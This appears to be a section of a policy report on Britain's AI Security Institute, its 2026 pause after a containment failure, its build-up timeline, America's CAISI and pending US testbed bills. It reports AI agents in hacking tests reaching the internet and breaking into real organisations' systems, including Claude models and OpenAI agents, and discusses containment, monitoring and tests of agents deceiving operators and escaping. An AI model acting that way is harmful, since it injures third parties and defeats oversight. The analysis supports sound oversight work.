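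The companies that build the models had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January but was not found until August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

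OpenAI's agents also gained internet access during hacking tests in July, then broke into Hugging Face (Ahmed, 2026, *OpenAI Report Explains How Its AI Agents Breached Hugging Face Systems*). Irregular attributes most of the problems it found to controls on internet access. AISI did fairly well on detection by comparison, noticing its incident after about three days, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest one. AISI also published its report within a week. In October it wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several practices for managing its risks, and that dangers now appear while companies are still developing their models.

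The whole industry was unprepared, which helps explain why AISI thought open internet access was acceptable. This is a weaker excuse for the lack of controls, because AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI also publishes guidance on sandboxing, so it should do better than common practice.

Still, rapid growth in staff is probably not the main cause. The models changed faster than AISI updated its decisions about them, which could also have happened at an institute that had not grown. A new testing body could avoid the mistake by reviewing its internet access and monitoring whenever it receives a much more capable model.

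### What the pause cost

The interruption lasted about nine weeks, from the alert on 28 July until around 1 October. If 20 technical staff on the maximum salary of £145,000 had spent all nine weeks on the repairs, their pay would have come to about £500,000, less than 1% of the £60 million that DSIT originally planned for the year. But 20 people could be almost a fifth of AISI's technical staff, and they would not have been writing tests or studying new models.

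The lost testing time was probably the more serious consequence. AISI described the pause as covering its highest-risk cyber evaluations, but it also said it could resume "most evaluation activity", which suggests that other tests stopped too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, and AISI ran out of time to finish testing it as an agent. The pause may have contributed if the people who would have run those tests were working on security instead.

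Some of the delay might have happened anyway. Anthropic suspended external hacking tests of its unreleased models for roughly a month, then resumed them with new safeguards around 1 September, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). If that suspension covered government testers, AISI could not have run such tests on Anthropic's new models for most of August, even if its containment had been perfect. The White House's request then kept new models from AISI in September. From 28 July to 11 October, AISI lacked at least one of two things, its riskiest cyber tests and early access to some new models, and for most of September it lacked both.

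AISI was running difficult hacking tests again by 10 November, when it began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range. A single run on that range can last well over a day, and the containment has to hold throughout. If the monitoring raises an alarm overnight, either the software has to stop the agent automatically or AISI has to pay someone to be on duty.

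## How long each step took

How long Britain took to build evaluation capacity depends on what counts as capacity. It had a small team of AI researchers in government after 11 weeks, and the team was testing models before their release within about eight months. But AISI needed more than three years to set up the containment its riskiest tests required.

### The timeline

The Frontier AI Taskforce's start date is reasonably firm. On 7 September 2023 the Taskforce wrote that its progress so far had taken 11 weeks, which implies a start on 22 June. On 30 October it described itself as 18 weeks old, which implies 26 June. The government had announced the Taskforce in April, so counting from the announcement adds about two months to each figure.

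| Date | Time since 22 June 2023 | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | 11 weeks | First research team |
| 30 October 2023 | 18 weeks | Network of 11 partner organisations |
| 5 February 2024 | 7½ months | Pre-deployment testing under way |
| May 2024 | 11 months | First published results, on models already public |
| November 2024 | 17 months | First published report on a model tested before release |
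| July 2025 | 25 months | Isambard-AI supercomputer opens |
| December 2025 | 30 months | More than 30 models tested |
| Spring 2026 | 34 months at most | More than 100 technical staff |
| 1 October 2026 | 39 months | Most tests resumed after the containment failure |

Two of these dates are uncertain. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote only that pre-deployment testing had begun. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later said that the Chancellor had announced a completed test of one unreleased model in the March 2024 Budget. AISI therefore finished its first test no later than eight and a half months after the start, but it didn't name the model. It also didn't announce when it passed 100 technical staff, so it may have done so well before spring 2026.

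### Three meanings of "having capacity"

The lowest standard is that an institute's own staff can test an unreleased model and report a result. AISI took seven and a half to eight and a half months to meet this standard. The demonstrations at the Bletchley summit came sooner, after about 18 weeks, but they relied heavily on partners and AISI did not regard them as robust evaluations.

A government that wants to test every important model needs more than this, because developers can release models at the same time. On 22 September 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three between them. The institute has to run several tests at once and finish them on schedule. In November 2024, after 17 months, Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI could run "multiple testing exercises at once, quickly and rigorously". The claim is plausible, since AISI had tested 16 models by then, but it was AISI's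 own and outsiders had no timetable to check it against. On a stricter reading, AISI still hadn't reliably met this standard in September 2026, when it ran out of time to finish testing GPT-6 Astra as an agent.

Doing all this safely is the most demanding standard. AISI ran cyber tests with open internet access until July 2026, when agents acted against real people. By 1 October, 39 months after the work began, it had made the three changes it promised, which it called a first phase.

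AISI did run some tests safely before then. Most of its early tests were roughly like asking a chatbot questions about microbiology, which can do little harm to anyone outside the test. AISI's containment was probably adequate for the models of 2024 and became inadequate as models improved. Meeting this standard once isn't enough, because each more capable model may make an institute's containment inadequate again.

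A minister who promised in June 2023 to build the capacity within a year would have met the deadline under the lowest standard, missed it by five months under the middle one, and missed it by more than two years under the highest.

### What made the start fast

Hogarth's measure of combined experience is a poor guide to AISI's ability, but it shows when the team grew fastest. The team added about four years of experience a week in its first 11 weeks, about 14 a week in the seven weeks before the summit, and only one or two a week from November to January.

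The summit deadline is probably part of the reason the early steps went faster than the later ones. The Taskforce used the date in its appeals to recruits and partners, and ministers had a reason to settle disputes quickly because the world's press was coming. The government even published a discussion paper on AI risk that contained previously classified information, which Hogarth called an unusual decision. However, some of the later slowdown came from Krueger and Chowdhury leaving, and Hogarth said he used the months after the summit to consolidate the team. The deadline also helped recruitment and publicity more than testing, which became serious only after the summit.

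The Taskforce had £100 million in funding before it had a team, so it could make offers and sign contracts that summer without waiting for the next budget. It can't have needed most of the money in the first few months, when it employed so few people, but recruits knew the money was there.

The effect of the prime minister's support is harder to assess. It brought the Taskforce a director from his own office and the loan of computing power. It must also have helped with less visible difficulties, but when Hogarth looked back in May 2024 he left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". Another government would find a list of those difficulties more useful than most of what he did describe.

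Two other causes mattered less than people usually say. The exceptions to open competition that let AISI hire senior people in bulk date from 2024, so they helped AISI expand but not hire its first team. Companies also shared unreleased models more slowly than their June 2023 promises suggested, so in the first year those promises probably helped more with recruitment than with testing.

### What money could not speed up

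Money can speed up test writing, but only up to a point. Ten specialists can write ten sets of questions at the same time, but each set still has to go through drafting, trials, revision and a human baseline, in that order. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, took five months even though AISI by then had plenty of staff and expert help.

Building trust took longer. Anthropic kept its first promise of access only after about a year. A larger budget would hardly have shortened the wait, because a new institute has no track record to show, which makes the first test the hardest to get.

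Security takes a long time to set up, partly because clearance depends in part on how long a recruit has lived in Britain, which more funding can't change. Good containment also requires knowing how agents misbehave, which AISI learned partly from its own failure. A new institute can now learn from AISI's incident report rather than from a similar incident of its own, and this may save it more time than any of AISI's software.

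Legislation has taken even longer. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung described government plans to give AISI a basis in an act of Parliament, a step they called critical to its power and independence. Two years later AISI was still an internal division of a government department.

### The American institute

The US institute started later and at first moved quickly. NIST announced it in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. On 7 February 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House official, as its first director. The UK institute had announced two days earlier that it had 23 technical researchers.

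Raimondo later added five more leaders, listed in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The new head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined the British Taskforce's advisory board the year before, so the two governments were drawing on the same small group of experts.

The UK and US institutes published their joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. This was 19 months after the UK announced its Taskforce in April 2023, but only 12 months after NIST announced the US institute. The most likely reason for the difference is that the US institute could work with a partner that already had tests, software and a relationship with the developers. The US timeline is therefore good evidence that a latecomer with a capable partner can move faster, but it is a poor guide to how long the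 US would have needed alone.

Each institute went through a change of government early on. Labour took office in Britain in July 2024 and kept AISI's funding and leadership. In the US, the administration that took over in January 2025 prepared to cut NIST. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of the agency's probationary employees (still in their trial period) expected to lose their jobs, and described the institute as "gutted". Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Cuts to probationary staff affect a new body most because so many of its employees are recent hires.

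The institute survived and became CAISI that June. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make it permanent, said it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk. But it has not had stable leadership in 2026:

- In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that he was still going through the onboarding process. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic.
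- His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.
- Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since then. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported.

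AISI also went through three directors in little more than a year, so turnover at the top can't by itself explain why CAISI stayed small. The pay ceiling can't either. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, over a quarter more than AISI's maximum of about $195,000. American AI companies pay so much that the higher ceiling may not help CAISI, but it hardly leaves CAISI worse off than AISI.

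CAISI's budget of about $10 million a year is a better explanation. It could not pay for 100 technical staff, even at AISI's rates, once computing and other costs are included. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that compares technical staff, CAISI has at most a few dozen. At the end of September its six teams covered hacking, chemistry and biology, agent security, frontier models, applied systems and partnerships. None was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, and the centre, unlike AISI, employs only US citizens.

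A small staff can still do good work. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, praises CAISI for doing rigorous work despite precarious funding. But Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately.

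Recent work that the public can't see is also hard to judge. Transformer reports that the administration blocked publication of the centre's model assessments in June 2026, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The ABC claim is too broad, because NIST still lists the joint assessment of Kimi K3 from July, an item on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance from the autumn. The halt seems mainly to affect assessments of American models, which matter most for a comparison with AISI.

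### Institutes in other countries

Opening an institute is quick compared with the other steps. Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents of AISI in an international network in November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit. Australia gained a dedicated centre in 2026, the year after Jade Leung went there to meet government leaders, as The New York Times reported.

Far fewer have shown that they can test an unreleased frontier model. Outside the US, only AISI received Mythos Preview for safety testing. This suggests that a director, an office and a place in the network are not enough to get such a model. It doesn't prove that the others lacked the skill to test it, because Anthropic chose who received it.

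Other countries may not need to build everything themselves. According to the AI Security Institute, Britain's 2024 partnership with Canada included plans for secondments between their institutes, so Canadian staff could learn on existing tests. A small country could reasonably specialise in one or two subjects and rely on partners for the rest. But it would then depend on its partners' access, and AISI lost its own access for several weeks in 2026 at the request of an ally.

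### Whether 2023 can be repeated

Only two institutes have a detailed public record, and they differ in almost everything, including money, political support, hiring rules and distance from the companies. They also helped each other. Nobody can use them to calculate how many months an extra £10 million would save, or to show that a summit helped more than a hiring exception. Even within Britain, nobody can separate the effects of the early advantages, because they all came from the same prime minister within a few months.

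One case is still enough to show that a government can go from one researcher to testing an unreleased model in under nine months, as Britain did. The American case helps rule out simple explanations, because the US had the leading companies on its own territory, a higher pay ceiling and respected experts, yet did not build an institute of AISI's size.

Hiring has become harder in some ways since 2023. The Taskforce could offer recruits the chance to build the first team of its kind inside a G7 government, an offer no later institute can make. Philanthropists now fund similar work outside government, and companies still pay far more than governments or philanthropists do. Peter Wallich points out in GovInsider that safety staffing at public institutions does not grow as fast as private AI research.

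There are also more experienced people to hire. In 2023 hardly anybody had tested a frontier model for a government, but now people who have done so regularly leave AISI when their two-year contracts end. A new institute can also use Inspect and more than 200 ready-made tests for free, so it could probably run its first test of a public model within weeks of hiring a few engineers. It would still need to gain a developer's trust before it could test an unreleased model.

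However, a new institute would have to do the work in a different order. AISI could start with chatbots and improve its containment later because the models of 2023 could do little on their own. An institute that opened now would be testing models that can break into a well-defended simulated network and that have attacked third parties during AISI's own tests. It would need monitoring, network controls and a tested way to shut down a run before its first serious hacking test, so it might well take longer than AISI did to reach that test, even if everything else went faster.

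## What US testbed bills would fund, compared with the British case

Congress gave CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. AISI's budget for 2025–26 is £66 million, or about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound, nearly nine times as much. In 2026 members of Congress wrote three proposals that would establish CAISI in law. One would authorize ten times its current budget, one would double it, and the third specifies no amount. Two would also create a testbed programme.

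In February, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, with one more senator from each party. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent, wrote the other two texts. The House science committee unanimously approved the first, H.R. 9363, in June. Its wording comes from the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The second, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is a much larger package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It had no bill number on 2 June, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* still described it as a draft later that month.

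| Text | Latest stage | Money for the centre | Testbed programme | End of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 (the Senate bill) | In committee since February 2026 | No sum | Yes, for seven years | No end date |
| H.R. 9363 (the House bill) | Committee approval, June 2026 | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | No | After five years |
| Great American AI Act (the draft act) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Yes, for seven years | After three years |

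None of the bills appears to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate by early December. Any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### What the bills mean by a testbed

The Senate bill defines a testbed as a "facility or mechanism, virtual or otherwise" with the equipment for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of technology, including AI. The tests should help people judge how well the technology performs, how far they can trust it and how easy it is to use. AISI's cyber ranges would fit this definition, but so would a laboratory that checks whether nurses can follow a hospital chatbot's instructions. The definition doesn't require a testbed to look for dangerous abilities or work with unreleased models.

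Section 102 of the bill is more specific. NIST and the Department of Energy would have a year to set up a joint programme with the government's laboratories, universities and companies. The programme would have to:

- develop automated tests that other people can repeat, where practicable
- work out how much computing power the tests need, and look for ways to use less
- give priority to security problems, including models that can hack on their own and threats from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons
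- offer developers the chance to volunteer their general-purpose models for testing
- hold a hackathon to look for weaknesses in AI systems

This is a reasonable list. The programme could use classified testbeds at the Energy Department's national laboratories, where some staff work on nuclear weapons. AISI found that small token budgets gave misleadingly low scores, a problem that the item on computing power addresses.

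The measures of success are less convincing, because the programme could do well on them without finding any dangerous abilities. Officials would judge it by how well it encouraged partnerships and by its effect on how companies and government agencies adopt AI. The bill would also let the two departments use the programme to discover new materials with AI, which may be worthwhile but is unrelated to testing whether a model is safe.

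The testbed sections of the draft act are almost the same but leave out the work on materials. Neither text gives the testbeds a budget. Both would make NIST pay the Energy Department for the computers, testbeds and expertise it used, and both would bar the Commerce Department from spending the Energy Department's money. Under the draft act, the commerce secretary could waive the charge. This is odd because the department that owes the money could excuse itself from paying, and a laboratory that expected no payment might offer less help.

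### What the centre could and couldn't do

The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department 90 days to establish the centre, and the other two texts would allow 60. These deadlines are easy to meet because the centre already exists. Any of the three would mainly give it a legal basis, so a future commerce secretary couldn't close it without Congress. AISI's leaders wanted the same protection in 2024 and still don't have it.

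The House bill would create the body most like AISI. Its director would sign voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems for risks to national and economic security, including hacking and weapons, and the tests could be classified. The director could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that US law treats as adversaries. The director would also join any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. This last provision may matter more than it appears to, because contact with Downing Street helped AISI in its early days.

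The Senate bill's centre would have a wider and vaguer job. Its mission is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary good practice for assessing AI. The bill lists 17 functions, which include testing and work on AI security, but also listing high-priority occupations for training and studying weaknesses in the supply of computer chips. A centre with a small budget could spend most of it on these other tasks.

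None of the bill texts would let the centre demand a model from a developer, so it would rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily, as AISI does. The Senate bill would add no enforcement power, and the House bill would give the director no power to regulate.

The Senate bill's confidentiality rules could cause problems. A company would decide which of its material is confidential, and only the company and the centre could see that material. The centre could give other agencies only combined information that doesn't identify the company. Read literally, the rules would stop the centre from showing confidential material to intelligence specialists who know which steps in making a weapon are hardest, or to AISI during a joint test. The company could presumably share the material with them directly.

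The equivalent rule for the testbed programme gives only the company and NIST access to the material, even though the Energy Department would jointly run the programme and its laboratories might carry out the tests. The draft act avoids this problem by giving access to everyone working on the programme.

Under the House bill, the centre could publish its evaluations, but it would need a company's consent to reveal information the company had provided. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This should make companies more willing to admit weaknesses, which is one of the main arguments for voluntary access in Britain. But a regulator might learn of a serious danger and be unable to act on what the company had disclosed. The bill doesn't make clear whether the centre's own test results count as information from the company.

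### Why an authorization isn't money

An American programme usually needs two laws. An authorization law creates the programme and may set how much Congress can provide for it. An appropriations law, which Congress is supposed to pass every year, then lets the agency spend money. Different committees write the two kinds of law, and the appropriation doesn't have to match the amount authorized. Congress could authorize $100 million for CAISI and then appropriate $10 million, or nothing.

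A body can also receive money without a law that specifically authorizes it. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received $10 million in each of the three financial years up to 2026, although no law had established it. The three-year total is about a third of AISI's budget for 2025–26.

Even an appropriation may guarantee less money than it seems to. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions that came with the 2026 money. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, so CAISI itself had no guaranteed minimum.

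The White House's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems. The other $5 million would cover research, published evaluations and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The request also includes 34 new posts for NIST's AI work. If the whole increase paid for those posts, it would come to about $470,000 each.

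The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had chosen, so it is less drastic than it sounds. But the House Science Committee briefing also shows cuts to NIST's work on quantum technology and biotechnology, and CAISI needs biologists to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

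Congress had not settled the 2027 budget two months after the financial year began. In April, some House members had urged the appropriations committee to prioritise NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce Justice Science and Related Agencies Summary* lists $725 million for NIST's research programmes, excluding local projects. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for the whole agency but no figure for CAISI, and the bill was still a committee draft on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually keep agencies at roughly the previous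 year's level, so CAISI probably started the year on $10 million.

### The attempt to raise the sum to $100 million

Obernolte thinks his own bill authorizes too little money. At the committee meeting in June, he offered one amendment to raise the annual sum from $20 million, which he called "insufficient", to $100 million, and another to remove the limit on technical experts. He withdrew both, Roll Call reported, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers but that they would be clearer when the bill was ready for the full House.

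Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted a larger sum but worried that the wrong figure could hold up the bill. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. At the July hearing Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop, he wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", a phrase AISI's staff also use.

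The disagreement is therefore mostly about the amount and the timing. But the version the committee approved still contains $20 million, less than the $27 million the White House had already requested. An authorized sum can become an informal ceiling, because appropriators who want to save money can point out that the specialists asked for no more. Passing the House bill unchanged could therefore make it harder for the White House to get the amount it requested.

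The House bill also authorizes money for longer than it would keep the centre open. The centre would close five years after the bill became law. If the bill became law in January 2027, the centre would close in January 2032, eight months before the end of the last financial year in the bill.

The draft act is the only one of the three that would let the centre collect money without waiting for an annual appropriation. The centre could charge fees to licensed private auditors and large developers, up to the cost of its work, and spend them directly, which would protect it in years when Congress failed to pass a budget. But it would first have to write rules setting the fees, and it would then depend partly on payments from the companies it evaluated. That dependence is less worrying than in an ordinary contract between a tester and its client, because the fees would be compulsory and a company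 couldn't withhold payment after a bad result.

### The sums beside AISI's budget

| Annual sum | Kind of figure | Share of AISI's £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026 | Appropriated | 11% |
| $20 million in the House bill | Proposed authorization | 22% |
| $27 million for CAISI in 2027 | White House request | 30% |
| $81 million (£60 million) for AISI in 2026–27, before the latest increase | Allocated | 91% |
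| $89 million (£66 million) for AISI in 2025–26 | Allocated | 100% |
| $100 million in the draft act | Proposed authorization | 112% |

The House bill would provide $120 million over six years, about 16 months of AISI's budget. The draft act's $100 million would give the US institute funding similar to AISI's, at least until AISI receives its extra £120 million, which could raise its budget to about $135 million a year.

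AISI's budget is at most $890,000 per member of technical staff, including all the institute's other costs. At that rate, $20 million would support about 22 technical staff and $100 million about 112. These figures are rough, but they show why Obernolte's amendment mattered. With $20 million a year, the US could have a good specialist team, but it would struggle to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards and loss of control at the same time, especially when several companies released models in the same month.

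The draft act's $100 million, though, would have to pay for licensing auditors, handling developers' incident reports and enforcing new transparency rules as well as testing. AISI does none of those other jobs. If the centre spent half the money on them, it would have less for testing than AISI has.

### The six parts compared

| Part | What AISI has | Senate bill | House bill | Draft act | What is missing |
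|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million in 2025–26 | No sum | $20 million a year | $100 million a year, plus fees | An appropriation |
| People | More than 100 technical staff | Up to 30 specially hired experts across NIST | Up to 15 at the centre | No limit on such experts | A way to hire a large team quickly |
| Computing power | Priority on public supercomputers | National laboratories' machines, at a charge | Nothing specific | National laboratories' machines, at a charge | A guaranteed share |
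| Tests and software | Inspect, private question sets and cyber ranges | Automated tests and classified testbeds | Evaluations and measurement research | Automated tests and classified testbeds | Money to replace tests that become too easy |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary for the centre, compulsory for auditors | A government right to test before release |
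| Containment | Sandboxes, live monitoring and tighter internet controls | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing for the centre or testbeds | Any requirement at all |

The limits on experts apply only to people hired outside the normal civil service rules, who can be paid up to the vice-president's salary. The House bill would let the centre appoint 15 of them, and as many other staff as it needed on ordinary terms. The Senate bill would raise an existing limit for the whole of NIST from 15 to 30, and the draft act would abolish that limit.

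AISI also has 15 senior staff on the British civil service regulator's list of special appointments. But it pays its extra allowance to technical staff at every level. An American centre with 15 well-paid experts would have to hire everyone else on normal government terms, including the engineers needed to build and run the tests those experts design.

The Senate bill would also make it slightly harder for agencies to borrow staff from outside government. Anyone who was not a federal employee but worked on AI for an agency under the bill would have to sign a certificate promising not to do work that only the government should do. The head of the agency would have to sign it too, and inspectors would check these arrangements every year. The rule would discourage companies from placing their staff in positions of influence, which is a reasonable aim. But AISI relied on secondees and part-time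 professors at first, and some of them led its research. In the US, a borrowed professor might be able to advise on a test but not decide what the government concluded from it.

In June, the House science committee approved a separate bill that would give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, which shares computing power and data with researchers. The resource is similar to the British one that AISI uses, but Roll Call describes it as being for researchers and students. AISI got priority access through a specific government decision, and an American centre would need a similar decision.

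The gap in containment is the most surprising, since all three texts would expand the testing of dangerous abilities. They were written before AISI's agents attacked real people in July, so that incident couldn't have informed them. If Congress takes the bills up again in 2027, it could add a short requirement for monitoring, limits on internet access and a tested way to stop a run. The technical details would be better left to the centre, because a law that listed approved controls would soon be out of date.

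The House bill and the draft act would both require an annual report to Congress that included the centre's budget and any shortage of staff. This would improve on the British system in this respect, because DSIT's accounts don't show AISI's spending separately. The American public could therefore know more about its smaller centre than the British public knows about AISI.

### Where the comparison fails

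The American government has more capacity to test AI than CAISI's budget suggests. The national laboratories have scientists who understand weapons, secure buildings where they can discuss them, and some supercomputers larger than Britain's Isambard-AI. Experts from other agencies already take part in tests. AISI's budget also understates Britain's capacity, because it leaves out public supercomputers and help from GCHQ, but probably by less. Public figures are not enough to work out the full cost of either system.

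Help from other agencies is still a poor substitute for permanent staff. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory has other work, and NIST would have to pay for that person's time. CAISI also can't make much use of the laboratories unless it has enough people to prepare the tests and deal with the developer before the scientist can contribute.

The most important difference may be that most leading developers are American. In September 2026, a White House request kept new models from AISI for several weeks without any new law. The administration could probably also get early access for its own testers, and it can offer companies government contracts and security advice. Britain has to rely much more on AISI being useful to them. A legal right to test would therefore matter less in the US, at least while the White House wants the tests to happen.

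That influence can also damage the tests. A president who is hostile to one developer might favour its rivals or block the publication of awkward results. AISI also answers to ministers, but they have less reason to protect a national champion because none of the largest developers is British. To make CAISI more independent, Congress would have to protect the centre's right to publish, not just increase its budget. The House bill leaves publication to the director, subject to NIST's usual internal review.

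Pay and hiring rules also make the budgets hard to compare. The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, stops at a little under $200,000, close to AISI's maximum, but all three texts would allow more for specially hired experts. Paying 100 experts even $200,000 each would use up the whole annual sum in the House bill. CAISI employs only US citizens, but far more AI researchers live in the US than in the UK, so it can recruit without asking people to move to another country.

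### A larger tester, private auditors or compulsory tests

Supporters of a larger government tester include Obernolte, Lofgren and, more vaguely, the White House. Their case is strongest for weapons tests, which may need classified knowledge. A larger tester is also the option closest to what Britain has done, so there is some evidence that it can work. Its main weakness is that if companies' cooperation is voluntary, even a well-funded tester can't examine a model that a company withholds.

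The draft act combines a larger centre with licensed private auditors. It would apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They would have to hire an auditor within a year, and the auditor would report on them twice a year. The auditor would have a legal right of access to their unedited records, staff and systems, which the government's own testers lacked.

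Auditors would check whether a company followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes committed by AI or loss of control. Private auditing could grow faster than a government department, because developers would pay for it and private firms can offer higher salaries.

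Auditors have a conflict of interest, since one that criticises a client may lose the contract. The draft tries to limit this by requiring auditors to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, and by letting the centre revoke their licences. The centre could also order extra audits to check earlier findings.

All this would make the centre's own expertise more important. Before licensing an auditor, the director would have to find every part of its plan adequate for every type of catastrophic risk. The director would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete. Someone who has never tested a frontier model would find it very hard to make either judgement. If the government used all the time allowed to set up the centre and appoint its director, only about seven months would remain to write the rules and license auditors before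 companies had to use them.

Twice-yearly reports are also poorly suited to how quickly companies release models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was much better at hacking, in November. Auditors would have to keep monitoring models between reports and warn the centre within seven days of deciding that an earlier conclusion no longer held. But the draft doesn't require them to finish testing a model before its launch, when a warning would be most useful.

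Cantwell has moved towards compulsory testing. Her February bill with Young relied on voluntary standards. In October she published a six-point framework under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test those models continuously, and independent auditors would check companies' compliance (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The framework isn't a bill, and a committee aide said the penalties, which might be civil or criminal, were still open to discussion.

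Compulsory testing would solve the problem of companies refusing to take part, and an American law could reach American developers much more easily than a British one. But testing every important model would need far more capacity than CAISI has. If the centre had only a few dozen people, companies would either have to wait or receive a test too quick to find much. Congress would have to fund the extra capacity first, or require tests for only the most dangerous abilities and add others later.

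Republican leaders are working on different plans. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was preparing his own AI bill in October without Cantwell. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate commerce committee, wanted "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety and a federal standard to address the growing variety of state laws. According to Roll Call, the draft act would also override many state AI laws. That could lose it votes that a bill dealing only with CAISI would keep.

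Cantwell's framework comes closest to dealing with containment, because it asks for standards on AI agents "escaping secure testing environments". The aide told Roll Call that the government might test whether AI could help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups tested whether agents could deceive their operators and escape. This division is sensible, but the outside groups would need containment at least as good as the government's. A private partner had built the hacking tests during which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.
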